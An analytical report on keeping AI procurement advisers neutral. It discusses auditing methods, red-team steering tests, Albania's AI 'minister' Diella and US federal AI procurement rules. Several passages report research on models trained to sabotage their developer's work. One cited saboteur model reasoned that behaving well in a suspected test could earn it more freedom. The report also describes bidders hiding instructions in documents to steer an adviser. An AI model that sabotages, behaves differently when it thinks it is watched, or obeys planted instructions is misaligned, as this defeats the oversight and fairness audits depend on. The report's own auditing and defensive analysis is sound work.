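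The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time when they had trained a model on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less when the model had learned from examples of it. Tools that inspect a model's internal numbers did worse overall than the best tools that only ask questions, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee a better audit.

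A real auditor has a harder job in some ways. The AI investigator knew that every model had something to find, and it was allowed ten guesses, which is generous. The ministry's auditor would also have to avoid accusing an honest supplier.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on five versions of Claude, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two not. An automated auditor ran about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

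The automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the scores hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores, and the ministry's auditors should also read the worst-scoring conversations.

The saboteurs had no training in hiding from auditors. Researchers have proved that someone could, in theory, plant certain behaviours in a model that no practical amount of testing would reveal. A clean audit is therefore stronger evidence against careless or widespread steering than against steering by a skilled attacker.

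Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs considered in its reasoning whether a request was real or a trap, and noted that good behaviour in a trap might earn it more freedom later. The ministry can make its tests harder to recognise by using real bids from past tenders and changing only the names or a few details. It also has to make sure, through the commitments and replays, that the model it tested is the one that later runs.

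### Testing how far each party can move the answer

All of these audits start with the adviser as it is. To find out whether it is steerable, the ministry should let people try to steer it. The audit could work like this:

1. The auditors choose 100 past tenders and run the adviser many times on each, to see how often it recommends each firm.
2. They draw one firm in each tender at random as the target. If the teams could choose, they would pick firms that were already close to winning.
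3. One team plays the contractor and can edit the system prompt. Another plays the official and can change the question, ask again or switch models, as far as the rules allow. A third plays the bidder and can rewrite the target's bid. Further teams could plant web pages or retrain the model.
4. Each team gets a fixed amount of time and money to make the adviser recommend the target.
5. The auditors run the adviser again and measure how far the target's chance has moved. They also record what each team spent and whether somebody who saw only the normal logs noticed anything.

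The bidder's team may change the wording of a bid but not the facts. If firm C cuts its price, the adviser should become more likely to recommend it, and that isn't steering. The contractor's and official's teams likewise shouldn't be allowed to add true and relevant information about the bids. Deciding what counts as relevant may take some judgement, so the auditors should do it beforehand.

For example, the official who asks five times and keeps the answer she likes would score 47 percentage points, because she raises firm C's chance from 20% to 67%. If the procedure allows only one run, with a seed she can't choose, this method would score zero. The auditors could also have the teams attack a draw. A bidder would score zero against a draw that uses a public beacon, while an official who could secretly rerun a draw ten times would score 69 points.

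The auditors need fresh runs in the fifth step because answers vary. A team that tries 50 prompts and reports the best result will look successful partly through luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 20% to 30%, the auditors need about 290 independent runs before the change and 290 after it.

A low score shows only that these teams failed to steer the adviser with this budget. A high score is much more informative, because it proves that somebody can steer it and gives a rough estimate of the resources needed. If a team moves the answer by 40 points in an afternoon, the ministry should assume that a bidder with a large contract at stake could do the same.

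*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave eight models a political quiz in 300 set-ups and 14 languages. The phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all substantially affected where a model seemed to stand. Experiments published on LessWrong did something similar for the contractor's position. Removing five short instructions with no political content cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers from about 80% to 34%. One of the instructions that seemed to matter was not to give "the essay" a title, possibly because "essay" suggests arguing for one side, but the measured effect was within the margin of error.

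Some audits test whether users can steer a model's answers. OpenAI asks angry questions to measure how far a slanted question pulls an answer. Vetto, a testing company, has designed a benchmark in which a simulated user uses leading questions and emotional appeals to press a model to take a side. Developers can also steer a model through training. Phan and colleagues trained a small model on roughly 1,000 prompts to make it more balanced, and raised its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%. They defined the midpoint with one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer per topic, and they warn that lopsided samples would skew the midpoint the model learns.

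Most of these studies change the conditions and record how the adviser's answer changes. People who want a particular result, and can adapt when an attempt fails, would probably move the answer further than these studies did.

### Who audits the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both tested their own models and used their own models as graders. Outsiders have mostly used graders from the same few companies. Phan and colleagues report scores from GPT-5.5, which they also tested. They found that other leading models ranked the candidates in the same order, but this doesn't rule out an error that all the graders share. The ministry should have people, including some chosen by the losing bidders, regrade a random sample.

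Anthropic published its requests and grading instructions, so Phan and colleagues could rerun the test, but a developer could also train for it. Phan and colleagues' training raised their small model's score on Anthropic's requests from 82% to 98%, even though it used quite different prompts. A developer that trained on the actual requests could presumably do at least as well without making its model any fairer on other subjects. Frazier and Reddie would therefore keep their cases secret until the test. Auditors could publish a commitment to the cases beforehand and reveal the cases afterwards, so that everyone could check that the auditors hadn't picked them to suit a supplier.

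An AI company that hires its own auditor gives that auditor a reason to be lenient, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did when they hired theirs. The ministry could use the same remedy, which was to assign auditors at random, pay them centrally and repeat their checks.

Frazier and Reddie would have a public commission run their tests. They think its panels are safe because "no one can pack a lottery", but they worry about its appointed members. They would protect these members as Congress protected the US Sentencing Commission, with staggered six-year terms, removal only for cause, and a limit on how many can come from one party. These rules help more against a president who wants to replace everyone at once than against an industry that is friendly with both parties.

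The auditing games suggest a direct test of the auditors. Suppose the ministry sends an auditor 20 advisers under code names and has secretly instructed four of them to favour a certain firm 70% of the time when two bids are equally good. The auditor needs only about 50 such pairs of bids to detect a tilt that large with 80% power. An auditor who passes all 20 is therefore careless, unlucky or dishonest, and the ministry can send a second batch to rule out bad luck. The code names matter because a bribed auditor would otherwise know which supplier to pass. Anyone who knows which four are tilted could sell that information, so the ministry should draw them by lot and have a court keep the list until the results are in.

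## How Albania and the United States have tried to secure neutral AI

The governments of Albania and the United States have both promised AI that favours nobody. Albania's prime minister relied on the idea that a machine has no interests of its own. The US government relies on contracts that require suppliers to document their models and let officials test them.

### Diella

On 11 September 2025 Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. He assigned it to oversee public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption". *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (Tirana Times, 2025) reports that he said Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. The avatar's speeches, including one to parliament, described it as having "no personal ambitions or interests" (Charter 97,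 2026).

Albania's appointment of an AI-created minister was largely symbolic, because the country's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, as the law firm Akin notes in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*.

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. AKSHI reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker of the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Diella was still a chatbot five months after Rama's promise. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August 2026, the plan was still for Diella to eventually help monitor purchases and evaluate tenders,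 according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

In December 2025 experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations gave a more favourable assessment. They concluded that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial, although they called Albania's overall compliance with EU standards "problematic". Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with Semanaj's account, because a chatbot that guides firms through forms could speed up procurement but could hardly make the decisions more impartial without playing some part in them.

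Rama was right that nobody can offer Diella a job or threaten its family. But an official could exploit the 60% coin even though it had no interests either. AKSHI could change Diella, and the prime minister could give AKSHI orders.

Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, had her own reason to worry about this. She told Shehu that she sometimes feared what her double would say, for example in parliament. (She is suing the government, and says she agreed only to a year as the e-Albania chatbot. The government rejects her claim.)

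### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albanian investigators carried out a large operation against an alleged criminal network at AKSHI. The operation led to restrictions on eight people, including the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The court put both women under house arrest.

The case concerns AKSHI's own purchases. SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, has examined 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total. It alleges that a group of officials and businessmen chose the winners in advance, inflated the prices, and used threats and violence against competitors, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

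According to IntelliNews, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, reported in August 2026 that prosecutors accuse senior officials of taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. In *Ermal Beqiri*, Myrta (2026) reports that the head of one IT company says men disguised as police abducted him in August 2025 to make him drop his challenges.

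These are allegations, and the case had not reached trial. When IntelliNews published its summary, prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them. By then Karçanaj no longer had to stay at home but did have to report to the prosecutors, as Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026) shows. In October she was still reporting twice a month while the investigation continued, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*

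Prosecutors describe two businessmen as central to the group. French authorities arrested one, Ermal Beqiri, in July after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian authorities arrested the other, Ergys Agasi, on 26 August. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeal court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested. In early November, *Dosja Agasi-Hyseni/ SPAK* (2026) still described prosecutors' suspicions about Agasi, not court findings.

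The allegations matter for Diella because AKSHI runs it, but they are about contracts, not tampering with Diella's answers, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a summary of a *New York Times* article, raises the question of whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. The article quotes a Dr Hoxhaj, who says that "only time will tell" but points out that the government has not interfered with the investigation.

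That is a fair point for the government, but a secret edit to Diella's instructions would probably be harder for prosecutors to discover than kickbacks and threats.

If the kidnapping allegation is true, it shows a weakness in any procedure that relies on losing bidders to complain. The ministry can commit to its adviser and keep a perfect log, but the log does little good if the losers are too frightened to ask for a replay. An auditor who replays every run without waiting for a complaint would solve this problem. Violence can also undermine a draw, because frightened firms can stay out of the pool.

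### Albania's new procurement model

In November 2026 Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement in which AI will support every step but humans will make the decisions. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, published by the government's Media and Information Agency, reproduces his speech. A central purchasing body will plan and run purchases for ministries, with help from the United Nations' procurement agency. Rama said the government was ready to start building the software, so most of what he described is still a plan.

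Diella would assemble a file on each firm from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to collect the documents themselves. Rama also said that Diella would supervise the technical specifications, the price limits and the evaluation of bids.

An official who receives the specification, the price limit and the scores from Diella may have little left to do but sign. Lawyers objected to the US Special Operations Command's notice on similar grounds. Writing specifications, setting price limits and scoring bids are also the steps where prosecutors think people interfered at AKSHI. Besides the inflated prices, they suspect that the criteria in some large tenders favoured particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

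Old corruption could affect the new system even if nobody tampers with Diella. Suppose a computer system is worth €1 million, but three earlier contracts for similar systems cost €1.3 million each because someone had rigged them. If the software sets price limits by averaging past contracts, it will set the limit for this contract at €1.3 million.

Rama argued in the same speech that scandals give a misleading picture, because one failed operation makes the news while 60,000 successful ones don't. Purchases negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the previous year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the EU.

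These figures are evidence against the claim that only a handful of people ever get public contracts. They are weaker evidence against the kind of rigging that prosecutors allege, because a tender with four bidders counts as competitive even if officials chose the winner in advance.

### The American order and the budget office's memo

The American rules for large language models bought by federal agencies start with President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies may buy only models developed under two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas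 such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order gives examples of what it is meant to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced such images for people of other races. The order says that while the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

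This is a reasonable position for a buyer, since the ministry wouldn't want an adviser whose developer had put any other goal ahead of accuracy. The concern about political slant also has some support, since most of the outside audits found that leading models lean left.

The second principle bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. Suppliers can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, test results or similar documents. The principle therefore allows a model to have a slant if its supplier is open about it. It also doesn't cover a slant that a developer created by accident.

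The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order on 11 December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the definition of neutrality without the words "such as DEI", so the rule no longer singles out one side's ideas. Agencies must ask suppliers for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
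- a summary of the model, its data or the whole system
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can also ask for the system prompt, the results of bias tests such as paired prompts, and any changes a reseller made, but it should avoid demanding the model's weights. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

The documents most likely to reveal steering are therefore optional. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that suppliers now had to measure and disclose political bias. But the compulsory list doesn't mention bias tests, though a summary of the model will often include some test scores.

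Writing on the legal site Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to revise those contracts only where practicable, though they should do so before extending one. Vought had a practical reason for asking for so little, since agencies often buy through resellers who can pass on only what the developer gives them.

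### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that many federal agencies use, had to turn the principles into contract terms. It published a first draft in early 2026, after the government's "very public breakup" with Anthropic, as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls it.

A June revision of the GSA's AI clause drew more than 75 comments, many of them critical. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does. A contractors' association said its members cannot "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Both had an obvious interest in lighter duties, but they were right that neutrality is hard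 to guarantee. A reseller can't see how the developer trained a model, and even the developer can't make it completely neutral.

The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate, objective and open about uncertainty. They must also tell the government within seven days if a material change makes the model noticeably more biased, less safe or less truthful.

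The government can run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke it, the supplier pays no more than 25% of the value of the affected order toward removing the model.

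The right to test improves on the memo because the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' reports about themselves. The seven-day notice is weaker, because a supplier could make a change as short-lived as xAI's July 2025 update to Grok, reverse it and still have six days left to report it. The supplier is also the first to judge whether a change was material.

The Pentagon kept the wording that GSA had mostly dropped. On 20 October, one day after the clause took effect, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent out three templates for applying the Unbiased AI Principles. One helps officials choose which documents to request, another lists what bidders should submit, and the third provides contract language. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory but let each part of the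 department adapt the language to the risk. A company that sells the same model to both buyers may therefore have to promise reasonable efforts towards accuracy in one contract and ideological neutrality in the other.

### When the buyer defines neutrality

Many of the clause's earlier critics welcomed the final version. "Hallelujah," said Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who thinks the changes show how unworkable the neutrality requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects the shorter clause to do much less harm, but he said it leaves a little room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

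Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias. But she objects to the term "unsolicited ideological content" because people disagree about what counts as ideological, and an agency could apply the label to whatever it dislikes and refuse to work with the supplier.

An official could use this power without suspending anything. Suppose a supplier makes $50 million a year in profit from federal contracts, and an official hints that its model's answers on some subject are ideological. If the supplier thinks ignoring him would raise its chance of losing a year's profit by five percentage points, ignoring him would cost $2.5 million on average. Changing a line in the system prompt costs almost nothing, so the supplier will probably change it. The contract would look the same, and if the supplier uses the same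 prompt for its other customers, they would get the new slant too.

Supporters of the rules reasonably reply that somebody has to decide how a model handles disputed subjects. If the government doesn't set a standard, the developer will set one in private, and voters can't remove the developer. The final clause also mainly calls for accuracy and candour about uncertainty, which most users want whatever their politics.

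This justifies a standard, but not one that officials can extend after they have seen the model's answers. If GSA published its criteria and a commitment to its test questions before buying a model, it would keep the right to test the model but give up most of its means of steering it. GSA may need to suspend a model immediately in an emergency, but it could be required to identify the failed test within a few days. Suppliers would then have less reason to fear a hint from officials.

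### Which points of influence stayed open

In Albania, the people who run the system can still steer it. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews reports that the government has yet to explain fully how Diella will oversee tenders. According to Shehu, AKSHI manages public databases and procurement processes as well as Diella. Taking a firm's details from public registers makes it harder for the firm to lie about itself. But if AKSHI also handles those registers, anyone who took control of the agency could alter either Diella or the data it relies on, and changes to the data might be harder to notice.

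American agencies can learn more about their suppliers, but neither the order nor the memo requires a supplier to commit to a model in advance or to let anyone replay its answers. The model that passes GSA's tests could therefore differ from the one that later compares bids. The memo exempts models under free open-source licences from its requirements. GSA's exemption from its rules on foreign control is narrower. It covers contractors' use of fully open models, which publish their code and data, but not of models that publish only their weights, although bidders would most need the weights for a replay.

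In both countries, officials can steer the adviser through the questions they ask. The American order permits partisan judgements when the user prompts them. This makes sense when an official wants a speech drafted, but it doesn't stop officials from rewording a question until the model recommends the firm they favour.

Neither the order nor the memo deals with bidders who hide instructions in their documents or try out their bids on the same model beforehand. The American rules were written to address political slant, and a preference for one maintenance firm over an equally good rival is not political. GSA could look for such a preference under its right to test for other factors, but someone would have to think of swapping the firms' names.
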